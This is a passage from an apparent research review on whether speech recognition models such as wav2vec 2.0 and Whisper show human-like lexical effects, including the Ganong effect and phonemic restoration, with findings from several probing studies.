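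In Pouw and colleagues' experiment on *run* and *rum*, an earlier sentence that made *run* more likely did not change the recogniser's output. An earlier word did matter in the French sentences, but it was usually much closer to the target. Training on French transcripts also directly rewards a model for using that word, since the spelling is wrong otherwise. Mohebbi and colleagues did not test models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether self-supervised training alone would lead a model to mark [livʁ] as singular or plural.

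### Ambiguous sounds in words and non-words

Knowing a word can also change how people hear the sounds in it. When a consonant is halfway between /d/ and /t/, listeners tend to hear /d/ before "-ash", because *dash* is a word and "tash" is not. They tend to hear /t/ before "-ask", because *task* is a word and "dask" is not. Psychologists call this the Ganong effect, after a 1980 experiment. They disagree about whether knowledge of words changes the perception of the sound itself or only the later decision about what it was. Kingston, in *Lexical knowledge does not improve discriminability*, found that word knowledge moved listeners' boundary between the two categories but did not make the sounds easier to tell apart overall.

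de Heer Kloots and Zuidema deliberately avoided this effect in their test of /l/ and /r/. The original experiment with listeners had used syllables like "tree" and "tlee", where the preference for /r/ might come from knowing the word *tree*. They changed the vowel so that none of the syllables was a word, and left the influence of words to later research.

Dawid examined this question in a bachelor's thesis, *Ganong-like lexical effects and categorical bias in neural ASR* (2026), using wav2vec 2.0 Base fine-tuned on English transcripts. A Canadian speaker recorded *dash*, "tash", *task* and "dask". Dawid then made two series of 11 sounds, from *dash* to "tash" and from "dask" to *task*, mainly by lengthening the delay between the release of the consonant and the start of voicing from 0 to 90 milliseconds. Dawid used de Heer Kloots and Zuidema's similarity measure, but compared both series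 with the same reference vectors, which were averages of the clear /t/ and /d/ from both series. A shift of an entire series would then be visible instead of cancelling out.

In the last layer, the boundary between /d/ and /t/ came 0.738 of a step earlier in the "dask"–*task* series than in the *dash*–"tash" series, a difference of about 7 milliseconds in the delay before voicing. Listeners would be expected to show a shift in the same direction. But the earlier layers showed no comparable shift, and layer 11 shifted in the opposite direction. Dawid considers the evidence for a word effect weak and unstable. With only one pair of series, even the shift in the last layer could come from a peculiarity of these recordings or of the sounds after the vowel.

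A larger experiment provides better evidence that it matters whether the surrounding word is real. Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, used 30 long English words and 30 invented ones with the same endings, such as *taxonomy* and "nastonomy". In each item, they took the consonant at the start of the last syllable, such as the [m] in *taxonomy*, and either added noise to it, replaced it with noise or replaced it with silence. Since both members of a pair had the same last two syllables, the sounds next to the consonant could not explain a difference between them.

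The team probed a large fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model and Whisper's encoder for place of articulation, manner of articulation and voicing. In wav2vec 2.0, the odds of a probe being correct were higher in real words than in invented ones, by a factor of about 1.8 for place and 2.5 for manner. A probe that was correct 80% of the time in invented words would therefore be correct about 88% of the time for place and 91% for manner in real words. There was no reliable difference for voicing. In Whisper's encoder, whether the word was real had no significant effect on any of the three.

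Gessinger and colleagues suggest that Whisper treats the two kinds of items alike because it is trained to output pieces of words, and an invented word may consist of familiar pieces. Another possible reason is that Whisper encodes information about words mainly in its decoder, as it seems to do for French spelling. The team did not probe the decoder, because its vectors correspond to pieces of text rather than individual sounds.

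The experiment took its design from phonemic restoration, an illusion in which listeners hear a missing sound when noise covers the gap but not when the gap is silent. Both models showed the opposite pattern, since the probes made more errors after noise than after silence. In the wav2vec 2.0 layer where the probes worked best, 74% of the confusions after noise were with fricatives, so the model seems to have processed the noise as a speech sound rather than as something covering one.

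The word advantage in wav2vec 2.0 is also averaged over all listening conditions, including clean recordings. The statistical analysis did not test whether the advantage was larger when the consonant was missing, as it should be if the model uses the word to restore the sound. Real words also contain longer sound sequences that occurred in the training data, so the advantage could come from familiar sequences without any representation of the word as a unit. Triphone subtraction leaves the same ambiguity. Both this experiment and Dawid's test of word status used recognisers fine-tuned to spell real words, so neither shows whether a self-supervised model would also have a word advantage.
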